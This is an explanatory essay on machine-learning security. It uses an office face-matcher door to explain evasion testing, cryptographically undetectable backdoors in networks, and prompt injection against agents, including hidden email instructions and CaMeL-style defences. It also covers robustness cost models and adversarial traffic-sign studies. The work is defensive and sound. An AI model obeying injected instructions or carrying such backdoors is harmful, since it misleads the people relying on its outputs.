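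Differential privacy needs almost no assumptions about the attacker. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, knows every other training record and has unlimited time. The guarantee requires that the trainer ran the procedure as described, with noise that the attacker cannot predict. It covers only the training stages in which the developer applied it. The VaultGemma Team warn against calling a model private when its developer protected only the fine-tuning data, since the model may already have memorised personal details during the much larger pretraining stage. The guarantee also does not cover evasion, so a face matcher trained with differential privacy may still misidentify someone wearing glasses designed to fool it.

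### Measuring accuracy under attack

Most models come with no useful proof that they resist evasion, so testers have to attack them. A typical attack on an image classifier requires access to the model's parameters. The tester calculates how a slight change to each brightness value would affect the model's error, then moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error. If a value has moved further than B(x) permits, the tester pulls it back to the limit. After perhaps a hundred repetitions, the tester checks the model's answer and, if it is still correct, starts again from a different point or tries another method. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all the attacks on it fail.

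Testing attacks separately can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose each of two attacks fools the model on a different fifth of the pictures, and the model otherwise makes no mistakes. Its accuracy is 80 per cent under either attack, but only 60 per cent against someone who can use both. *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017), an early guide from the Software Engineering Institute, suggested averaging over different manipulations as one possible summary. An average may suit a customer who expects a known mixture of attacks, but it overstates the model's accuracy against attackers who can choose among them.

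The same guide defined robustness as a model's usefulness under manipulation divided by its normal usefulness. If a model's accuracy falls from 92 to 10 per cent under attack, it scores 0.11, and a hardened version that falls from 80 to 60 scores 0.75. It is safer to report both accuracies than the ratio alone, because a model that gives everyone the same name is equally bad with and without an attack and so scores a perfect 1. The guide also worked out when hardening is worthwhile. In this example, hardening lowers accuracy by 12 points on ordinary pictures and raises it by 50 on manipulated ones, so it is worthwhile if attackers manipulate more than about 19 per cent of the pictures (12/62). Laboratory tests cannot establish that percentage, because it depends on who tries to use the system once it is deployed.

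An attack that works on an ordinary model may fail on a defended one for reasons unrelated to real robustness, so a test that relies on it can be misleading. Suppose the supplier adds a step that rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Most tiny changes now disappear in the rounding, so the calculation that guides the attack no longer gives a direction in which the error increases. The attack stalls, and the measured robust accuracy rises sharply. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the direction as if the step were absent, make a change large enough to survive it, and check the result on the complete model.

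Testers therefore have to adapt the attack to the defence. If the defence adds random noise, they average over many draws of the noise. If it includes a detector for suspicious pictures, they search for a picture that deceives both the classifier and the detector. They also look for signs that the attack is malfunctioning. For instance, an attack should succeed almost every time when it may change the picture without limit, and giving it more steps should not make it worse. Cohen and colleagues cite a series of defences that seemed to work until stronger attackers broke them, and they considered adversarial training the most successful of the defences without a proof. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly.

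Public leaderboards make such results easier to compare. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a common set of strong attacks. Its best-known test uses small colour pictures from ten categories and lets an attacker change every brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The leading models of 2024 had a robust accuracy of roughly three-quarters on this test and an ordinary accuracy above 90 per cent. After a decade of work, changes that most people would hardly notice could still make the best models fail on about one picture in four, even though the task was far easier than recognising a face in a crowd. A common set of attacks cannot be adapted to every entry, so a high rank gives less assurance for an unusual defence than for ordinary adversarial training.

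Measurement is even harder for language models. An attacker can write anything that fits in the input, without staying close to an original text, so B(x) has no natural limit. Testers also often have to judge whether an answer counts as a failure. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attack prompts may not stop new ones. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that they defeated most of the published language-model defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each defence.

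A robust accuracy of 75 per cent means that testers, using particular methods and limited to a set amount of computing time and a set range of alterations, failed to make the model misclassify 75 per cent of the test pictures. Relying on this figure in practice means assuming that real attackers are no more capable than the testers and keep to the same limits, that the test pictures resemble those in use, and that the developer did not train on them. Better attacks can later lower the figure even if the model stays the same, whereas a correct proof of robustness would still hold.

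### Looking for a planted backdoor

Attacks of this kind search for weaknesses near ordinary inputs, so they are of little use against a backdoor, whose planter can choose a trigger that nobody else would try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept aside. But the company may have built the model to approve any application in which the last digits of the requested amount follow a secret pattern, and it may sell that pattern to applicants. The paper proves that, under common cryptographic assumptions, the bank cannot detect some backdoors of this kind.

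One way to plant a backdoor works for any model and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A dishonest trainer adds a small routine that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. The routine changes the model's answer only if the signature is valid, which it almost never is. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to notice the difference. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that is, functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Few cryptographers doubt this, although nobody has proved it. Someone who reads the parameters may well find the routine, because this construction does not hide it, but still cannot produce an input that triggers it.

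Their other main result concerns an inspector who sees everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that multiplies the input by random numbers, passes the results through cosines and learns only how to weight them:

f(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ from a bell curve. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but hides a secret k. Adding k to any input shifts each gᵢ·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so every term in the sum changes sign and the answer flips. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can distinguish such a network from an honest one unless it can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Designers base encryption meant to withstand quantum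 computers on these problems. The dishonest trainer can use the data and procedure that the bank prescribed and tamper only with the random numbers.

Even if some future training procedure always produced models perfectly robust to evasion, a dishonest trainer might still deliver one that no efficient inspection could tell from a robust model, although every input had a nearby alteration that changed its answer. Randomized smoothing partly avoids this problem because its proof requires no assumption about the base model. If the bank adds the noise itself, the certified radius holds even for a model from a dishonest supplier. But a supplier who knows how much noise the bank uses can design a trigger larger than the radius. Retraining for a few rounds may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network so that the usual adjustments leave it unchanged.

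It is less clear how far these results apply to the models people actually use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof for a fully informed inspector covers networks with a single layer of random numbers from a known distribution. A large pre-trained model has many layers, and nobody knows in advance what distribution its parameters should follow. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that, with the cosine construction, anyone can efficiently compute attacks at least as strong as those the secret makes possible. The backdoor is still undetectable, but its owner gains no advantage from it.

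Their own construction works for certain networks with many layers, and no detector can reliably recognise it, even with unlimited computing power. It lets the trainer change an input drastically while barely changing the output. This would be serious for a face matcher that controls a door, because the door opens when two lists of numbers are close together. In an experiment with small pictures of clothing, the network placed a heavily altered ankle boot much closer to the original picture than to another ankle boot chosen at random. The construction requires a first layer of random numbers that training never adjusts, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. An ordinary face matcher, whose first layer is trained along with the others, does not meet these conditions. Other researchers have shown how to hide backdoors in any network, but their method relies on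 a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who poisons the training data by influencing only its labels cannot create a backdoor whose trigger rule is both easy to install and hard to reconstruct. If the training procedure learned the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a trigger that depended on one secret position became easier to install and to reconstruct at the same rate. With a trigger based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither attacker nor defender did better than chance.

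This result is encouraging if the office fears that somebody slipped labelled photographs into the supplier's collection, but much less so if it fears the supplier's own engineer, who controls the random numbers and the parameters. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor. An inspector who has never seen the earrings has no examples from which to reconstruct the rule, and the result does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. The paper is a recent preprint by a single author, though the central step of the proof is short and easy to check.

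Goldwasser and colleagues looked for ways to avoid depending on detection. The trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, using random numbers that the customer provided or that several independent parties generated together. Producing this proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The customer must also be able to specify exactly which procedure the supplier should run, but an office that buys a finished door is mostly paying the supplier for that knowledge.

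## What the application adds: access, privileges, checks and limits on damage

An office that cannot inspect how its supplier trained the face matcher can still control how much an attacker gains by fooling it. The office decides which door the reader opens, whether people also need a badge, and who looks at the logs. None of these decisions changes the model. A rough formula for the loss the office should expect in a year separates the model's contribution from the rest:

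expected loss = n × q × b × L

Here n is the number of attacks that reach the model, q is the probability that an attack fools it, b is the probability that no later check stops the attacker, and L is the average damage before somebody ends the attack. Only q is a property of the model. Suppose 20 people a year try to enter the server room in disguise, and the matcher admits a quarter of them. If nothing else stops them and each does $8,000 of damage, the office loses $40,000 a year. If the office adds a badge check that stops nine in ten of those admitted and an alarm that halves the damage, it loses $2,000 a year with the same matcher.

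The formula is crude because attackers adapt. A burglar who sees a badge reader may steal a badge first, which raises b towards 1. But the formula still shows what a deployer can change: access to the model, what the output may trigger, later checks, and the time it takes to notice and repair the damage.

### Who can reach the model, and how often

Suppose the supplier also sells face matching over a network. An attacker who wants to copy the model (extraction) or find a disguise that fools it (black-box evasion) must query it many times. The supplier can hinder both attacks by making customers register, limiting the queries per account, and returning "match" or "no match" instead of a similarity score.

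Hiding the score matters because an attacker can use it to guide his search. If a new pattern on a pair of glasses raises the similarity from 0.41 to 0.43, he keeps it and tries another small change. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) lists confidence scores among the risks of a working system, but adds that a system without them is much harder to use correctly. For example, a bank that never sees the scores cannot send doubtful matches to a clerk for checking.

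If accounts are free, an attacker can get around a limit per account by opening more of them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key, so that getting access takes more effort or carries more risk for the attacker than attacking the model. They also suggest replacing the model regularly, for instance by retraining it every quarter, because an attack prepared against the old model may fail against the new one. The supplier has to pay for the training and repeat its security tests each time.

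Attackers can also exploit limits on attempts. At the office door, someone who deliberately fails the face check five times locks out 200 employees for ten minutes. No such limit works once the supplier ships the model to customers' own computers, where anyone can query it as often as they like.

### What the output may trigger

If the language model that reads visitors' emails and issues day passes can use every function of the office's access-control software, a visitor who hides the right instruction in an email may obtain a permanent pass to the server room. The office could instead give the model a single function, which works only if an employee has already registered the meeting and issues a pass that opens the lobby and meeting rooms and expires at six in the evening. Ordinary software enforces these conditions, so the wording of the email cannot change them. A successful prompt injection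 would then give the visitor, at most, access to the lobby and meeting rooms until six that evening.

This is the principle of least privilege, which is much older than machine learning. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), in guidelines for providers of AI systems, applies it to any component that can amend files or send output elsewhere, and recommends fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. Restricting privileges makes the system less convenient, because a contractor who stays for two weeks, or a cleaner who needs the basement, has to ask a person for a pass. If the office adds a function for each such case, it gradually restores the privileges it removed.

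### Independent checks before the action

A badge reader beside the camera hinders evasion, because a disguise alone no longer opens the door. It also costs money, slows people down and shuts out employees who leave their badges at home. If a disguise fools the matcher one time in four and an attacker can get a badge one time in ten, an attacker succeeds at both one time in forty, if the two are independent. That figure does not apply to a dismissed employee who kept her badge, because she needs only the disguise and still succeeds one time in four.

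Adding a second face matcher may provide less protection than requiring a badge. In *Odyssey*, a report for the US research organisation MITRE, Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) cite experiments in which images designed to fool one neural network also fooled others. They also describe treating disagreement among several models as a sign of attack. This works while the models make different mistakes, but an attacker who can query all of them can search for an image on which they agree.

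A person makes different kinds of mistakes than a model does. But if a guard approves 300 entries a day and one intruder tries to get in each month, the guard sees roughly 6,000 legitimate faces for every intruder. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Human approval therefore protects best where requests are rare and serious, such as a new pass for the server room.

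### Noticing misuse and undoing it

For systems that keep learning while in use, McGraw and colleagues recommend periodic resets to a known state, which limit how long the effects of poisoning last. A reset also discards what the system had correctly learned, such as how an employee looks with a new beard.

Someone with access to the computer could instead alter the model's parameters directly. Winder and colleagues describe a test for this, in which the defender sends the model random inputs, records the answers, and later checks whether those inputs still produce the same answers. The test should reveal a crude alteration but would miss a well-made backdoor, because random inputs almost never contain the trigger.

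To catch evasion, Raff and colleagues recommend that people carefully recheck a random sample of decisions. How large the sample should be depends on the attack. If an auditor checks 1 per cent of decisions, an attacker can succeed 69 times before the chance of discovery reaches 50 per cent. That rate is enough against a spammer who sends thousands of messages, but it would almost certainly miss a burglar who needs to get in only once. At the server room, where perhaps five people enter each night, a guard could review every picture the next morning.

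Detecting an intruder the next morning may be too late, however. The office can cancel a pass in seconds, but this doesn't recover files the intruder has already copied, so detection reduces the loss only when the damage is slow or reversible. Faster alarms take staff time, and McGraw and colleagues note that people start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

### What deployment exposes

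Building a system around a model also gives attackers more to attack. In January 2020, McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning divided a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and listed 78 risks, including ordinary engineering mistakes. They identified three areas open to attack: the data sources, the engineering process and the deployed system. Winder and colleagues arranged attacks by the stage at which they occur and noted that tampering is possible as soon as a model exists. They also included a second evaluation after the model is integrated into a system, because tests of the model alone can miss faults that arise when the two are combined.

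Such faults can arise in preprocessing. Suppose the door's software always crops the largest face in the frame. If a visitor holds a poster of an employee's face beside his own head, the software may send the poster to the matcher, which then correctly recognises the employee. Some inputs can also overload a system. Winder and colleagues report experiments in which specially designed inputs increased a network's energy use by a factor of up to 200, which could make a busy service unusably slow.

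Model files can be dangerous to open because some formats can contain code that runs when the file loads. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises developers to treat model files from third parties as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them. It also asks developers to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that customers can detect later changes. The fingerprint does not reveal a backdoor that the supplier planted before computing it. The libraries that run the model may also have bugs that an attacker can exploit with a malformed picture.

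The application keeps receiving data after installation. If the personnel department's feed fails to report a dismissal, the door will correctly recognise the former employee and let her in. For labelled training data, Raff and colleagues propose a digital signature over each example and its label, which would reveal a later change to either. It would not protect against a dishonest labeller who signs false labels.

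McGraw and colleagues point out that an attacker can also get between a model and whatever receives its output and replace that output. People may not notice, because they already find the model's decisions hard to explain. Connected tools give attackers more openings. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, which are language models that can plan and act through other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that gets an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware.

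The logs help the guard notice an attack, but they are also a target. A thief who copies them gets recent pictures of all 200 employees, taken by the same camera he needs to fool. Under the 2023 guidelines, providers should treat logs as sensitive data, so the office must restrict access to them and decide how soon to delete them. If it deletes them too soon, it won't have them to investigate a break-in discovered months later.

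### Limiting prompt injection by design

Prompt injection is the attack against which protections outside the model now matter most. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares it with SQL injection, an attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes some of that text as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as an instruction.

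Current language models have no such internal separation. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the text it reads, or mark a stranger's email as data. Either measure may make an attack harder, but neither enforces a boundary. David C concludes that developers may never be able to remove the weakness fully, though his argument doesn't prove that every future model will have it. But an average failure rate close to zero would not be enough, because attackers can keep rewording an instruction until it works.

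David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with authority that somebody without authority can misuse. Designers should assume that an attacker may gain direct control of any tool the model can call. He therefore adopts a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges while processing someone's text than that person has. Under this rule, the day-pass assistant could request a pass while reading a stranger's email, as the stranger could, but could not issue one. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

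Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply similar limits. The most restrictive lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results, so nothing in a retrieved document can influence it. A more flexible design makes the agent fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing him. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the contents of the email.

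To search a large set of documents, an application can have a separate copy of the model read each one and answer only yes or no. In a search for invoices, a malicious file can then do little more than cause the model to mistake it for an invoice. Another design deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply, which makes it harder for a customer to manipulate a sales assistant into offering a discount.

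The other two designs divide the work between models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR, and the privileged model can instruct a tool to send the message to VAR without seeing the address.

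*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this further with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model turns the request into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

Suppose an employee asks for tomorrow's visitor list to be sent to the first visitor's host. The program fetches the list, has the quarantined model find the host's address in the visitor's email, and sends the list there. If the visitor wrote an outsider's address in the email, the model may well return it. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from a stranger, and a policy stops the message because visitor lists may go only to employees. A fixed plan without these records would have sent the list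 to the outsider.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a suite of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. The suite plants hostile instructions in the data that tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss of usefulness, but somebody also has to write the policies, and if these often require the user's approval, the user may tire and approve actions without checking them. The guarantee covers only actions that the policies forbid, so a document containing hostile instructions can still cause the agent to produce a false summary.

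Later evidence is mixed. *SPILLWAY* (2026) cites an attack that forges metadata inside untrusted text and defeats most of the defences tested, but not CaMeL's strict policy. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's principle to agents that run shell commands and found less benefit. Neither this adaptation nor Progent, a system for restricting an agent's privileges, reduced successful attacks by an amount distinguishable from chance. Only a defence trained into the model itself gave a measurable improvement. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which this was measured.

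The *INFUSE* results apply to its own adaptations, not the full CaMeL system, which replaces the agent's whole way of working. A likely difficulty is that a shell command can do almost anything, whereas a function that issues lobby passes can do one thing. The results are still a warning to buyers that a product may follow CaMeL's principle without providing its protection. They also show that training the model to resist injection remains worthwhile, though it comes with no guarantee.

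In the meantime, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and give them only low-risk tasks.

### Can a good design replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies can manage the risk of attacks on their models without making the models robust. Their argument has four premises:

1. The risk from an attack is its probability multiplied by its cost.
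2. A robust model costs more to train, often 100 to 1,000 times as much in computing, and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.
3. Most companies face few attacks that depend on the weaknesses of machine learning, because attackers have easier methods or lack the necessary knowledge.
4. Where such attacks are realistic, changes outside the model can often reduce the risk more cheaply.

They conclude that a company should first assess its risks and improve the design of its system, and pay for robustness only if a serious risk remains.

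To compare the two kinds of model, let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a mistake caused by an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as others. The expected costs are equal when

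cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. For a model with 95 per cent accuracy and attacks on 1 per cent of inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must then be more than 94.05 per cent accurate, and more accurate still to justify the cost of training it. If it is half a percentage point less accurate than the original and costs an extra $45,000 to train, then over a million decisions it pays for itself only if each mistake costs more than $10.

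The result changes completely when attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. Writing r for cₐ/cₙ and solving the same equation gives

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

| Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary mistake (r) | Acceptable loss of accuracy if 1% of inputs are attacks | Acceptable loss if 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 47.7 points | 8.6 points |

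Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. In their example, a bank grants a loan by mistake. An honest customer may repay it, or a court can make him, while a fraudster moves the money abroad, so the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. At the office door, an ordinary mistake usually leaves an employee waiting for the guard, while a successful attack may lead to a stolen server. The advice against robustness therefore depends mainly on p being very small.

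They base this on judgement and eight published cases. They consider attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model generally impractical, because someone who has broken into a hospital's computers to manipulate a scan could more easily alter the patient's record. For attackers with partial knowledge, they cite experiments in which at most 33 per cent of attacks succeeded. That figure is less reassuring where attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, an attacker allowed five attempts at the office door before the lockout would get in about 87 per cent of the time.

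Of the eight cases, a fraud against a Chinese government tax office best supports Raff and colleagues' argument. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the office's face recognition check, and obtained $77 million through invoices. A model that resists tiny changes to pixels would probably not have helped, because the criminals presented convincing pictures of real people. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, which would have prevented much of the fraud however well the face matcher worked.

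Raff and colleagues' argument is weaker in two other cases. In one, researchers printed a patterned sticker that stops a face recognition system from recognising the person wearing it on a hat. Raff and colleagues reply that a person could crop the sticker out of the picture, and that such a strange hat attracts attention. Both replies depend on someone watching, as at a front entrance, but nobody is watching the server room at night. In the other case, researchers copied a translation service by querying it. Raff and colleagues object that the researchers copied only one pair of languages, and that a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times to cover every pair on offer. But a competitor might want only one pair, such as English and Japanese.

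Raff and colleagues acknowledge an exception in the case of Cylance, a maker of antivirus software. Researchers took the product apart, found features that its model associated with harmless programs, and added them to malicious files, which the product then classified as safe. The company could not limit queries or keep the model secret, because every customer had a copy, and a person could not review each file before it ran. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case.

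They also say that an operator can solve theft of training data without a robust model, by adding differential privacy to the service's answers. This may work if the service answers a limited number of questions, but each further answer weakens the privacy guarantee. To keep a fixed limit on what the answers reveal, however many questions people ask, the operator has to apply differential privacy during training, which brings back the loss of accuracy that protecting only the answers was meant to avoid.

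Their exceptions include governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also expect the balance to shift as ordinary security improves, because attacking the model may then become the easiest way in. An office with a badge reader, a guard and well-kept logs has reason to re-check its matcher, since a burglar who finds every other route closed will try to fool it with a disguise.

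## Why a verdict on one does not settle the other

Suppose two assessors examine the office door. One reports that disguises fool the face matcher a quarter of the time, and the other reports that no stranger got past the front entrance in a month of attempts. Both may be right, but neither report alone is enough to establish whether the door is secure.

A system can be secure even if its model is vulnerable, because other parts may stop the attack or make the error harmless. Other parts may also add weaknesses or cancel the model's guarantees, so a sound model does not ensure a sound system. Users and attackers deal with the whole system. Assessing a deployed system therefore requires examining both the algorithm and the application.

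One counterexample is enough to show that security at one level, the algorithm or the application, does not imply security at the other. How much this matters in practice depends on how large the gap between the two levels is, which researchers have measured for cars that read traffic signs and for systems that protect training data.

### Stop signs in a simulator

Several groups have printed patterns that make an object detector overlook a stop sign. They usually counted the video frames in which the detector missed the sign, without checking whether a car would have driven past it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both. They tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors, printing the altered signs at full size and filming them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4.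 For each stretch of road, they measured how often each detector missed the sign. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with its detector failing at random at the measured rates. The car's tracking, planning and braking used standard methods, some from working driving systems.

The detectors missed the altered signs about 45 per cent of the time on average, but the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each speed for each combination. The main reason was the tracking software, which keeps a sign on its list until the detector has missed it in many consecutive frames. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres, one of the detectors still recognised the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames, so the sign was on the list when the car had to brake.

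Some of the gap comes from how researchers count successes. The attack on YOLO v2, an older detector, had an average success rate of 71 per cent across all distances. But YOLO v2 could not recognise even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away, and its average miss rate for the clean sign was 66 per cent. Beyond 10 metres, it recognised the altered sign at least as often as the clean one. The attack on the newer YOLO v5 had a real effect. Between 30 and 25 metres, it recognised the clean sign in 89 per cent of frames and the altered one in 48 per cent.

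Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances between where the detector first recognises a clean sign and where the car must start braking. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign within this range, and the share of runs in which the car crossed the line. The original attacks had caused no violations under any of these conditions.

| Detector | Misses, original attack | Misses, redesigned attack | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
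|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 33% | 85% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 34% | 66% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 27% | 57% | 10% (after a further adjustment) | 80% | 100% |

The same car, with the same detectors, went from no violations to violations in about 70 per cent of runs. Its tracking and braking had protected it when attack designers ignored them, but gave much less protection once the designers took them into account.

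An older attack on pedestrian detection, a printed T-shirt that makes its wearer hard to detect, led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs without any redesign. The collision rate, averaged over three detectors, was 7 per cent at 25 miles per hour and 80 per cent at 35. Most of the difference came from the car's speed, which a test of the detector alone would not include.

These experiments show clearly that a system can withstand attacks that fool its model, because the researchers observed both the model and the system. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens on real roads, because the attackers knew the detector's parameters, the car was simulated, and ten runs is a small sample. If the true violation rate at one speed were 20 per cent, there would still be about a one in nine chance of seeing no violations in ten runs.

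### Four cars on a rooftop

The same research group later tested cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They drove the cars past altered signs on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The researchers did not know what detectors the manufacturers used, so they prepared the attacks on publicly available ones. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to see it.

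They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car. The success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against unfamiliar academic models. The reported rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with a reported rate of 90 per cent fooled none of the cars, while one with a reported rate of 19 per cent fooled one car every time.

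This is weaker evidence for the first premise than the simulator study, because the researchers could not see the output of the cars' detectors. The signs may have fooled a detector without fooling the car, or they may not have fooled the detector at all. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, one of which they did not test.

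The study's more general finding concerns memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To make the car respond to a fake sign, it has to work only once. If the approach consists of m such moments and the attack works at each with probability x, then

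chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attack must fool the detector every time to hide a sign but only once to fake one. Over five moments, an attack that works half the time on the detector therefore hides a sign from the car 3 per cent of the time and fakes one 97 per cent of the time. In one published pair of attacks, the hiding attack was about three times as effective as the faking attack when measured on the detector. After allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues calculated success rates of 45 per cent for hiding and 88 per cent for faking, so an assessor who looked only at the detector would have warned the manufacturer about the less effective attack.

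The formulas assume the moments are independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at one distance may well fool it at the next. Memory also cannot explain all the results on the roof, because the car without memory resisted every attack and the car that failed had memory.

The office could have the same problem. Suppose the door's camera takes five pictures of each visitor, and a disguise fools the matcher on any one picture a quarter of the time. If the door opens when any picture matches, the disguise works 76 per cent of the time. If all five must match, the disguise works about once in a thousand attempts, but an employee whom the matcher recognises in 95 per cent of pictures gets in only 77 per cent of the time. These figures again assume that the results for each picture are independent. The matcher would get the same laboratory score in both designs.

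Other researchers have attacked real cars successfully. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) describes a demonstration where the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla swerve by putting a small sticker on the road. He still expected robustness to come mostly from the system around the model. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour limit may stop anyway because its radar detects crossing traffic. But he warned that attackers can compromise several parts at once or find a single part that everything depends on.

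### When a filter cancels a proof

A well-protected model can lose that protection when it is part of a larger system. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases in which a component meant to protect the system caused the loss.

Suppose the supplier of the face matcher trains it with differential privacy at ε = 1, after removing near-duplicate pictures, as most developers of large models do. One photograph can determine whether the filter keeps or removes many others. The privacy proof limits the effect of changing one record in the data that the training procedure receives, but changing one record in the original collection may alter hundreds of those records.

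Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on a standard collection of small colour pictures. They started with two versions of the collection that differed in one picture. After near-duplicates were removed, the versions differed in 256. They then trained models with differential privacy and measured how well an attacker could tell which version a model was trained on. For a proven ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, they estimated that the whole system's true ε was at least 7.5, 17 or 22 respectively. At ε = 7.5 the attacker's odds can rise by a factor of about 1,800, compared with the 2.7 that the supplier promised at ε = 1.

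The researchers trained 128 models, too few to establish a value as high as 22 just by counting the attacker's mistakes, so the estimates presumably also depend on assumptions about how the attacker's scores vary. But the 256 changed records are enough to show that the promised limit failed, whatever the exact figures. The program had no error, and the proof was correct for the filtered data, but the people the supplier wanted to protect were in the unfiltered data.

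Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models leak repeated data far more readily and differential privacy weakens with every copy. A supplier who removes duplicates and also trains with differential privacy has to prove a limit on leakage for the two steps together, which is harder than proving one for the training alone.

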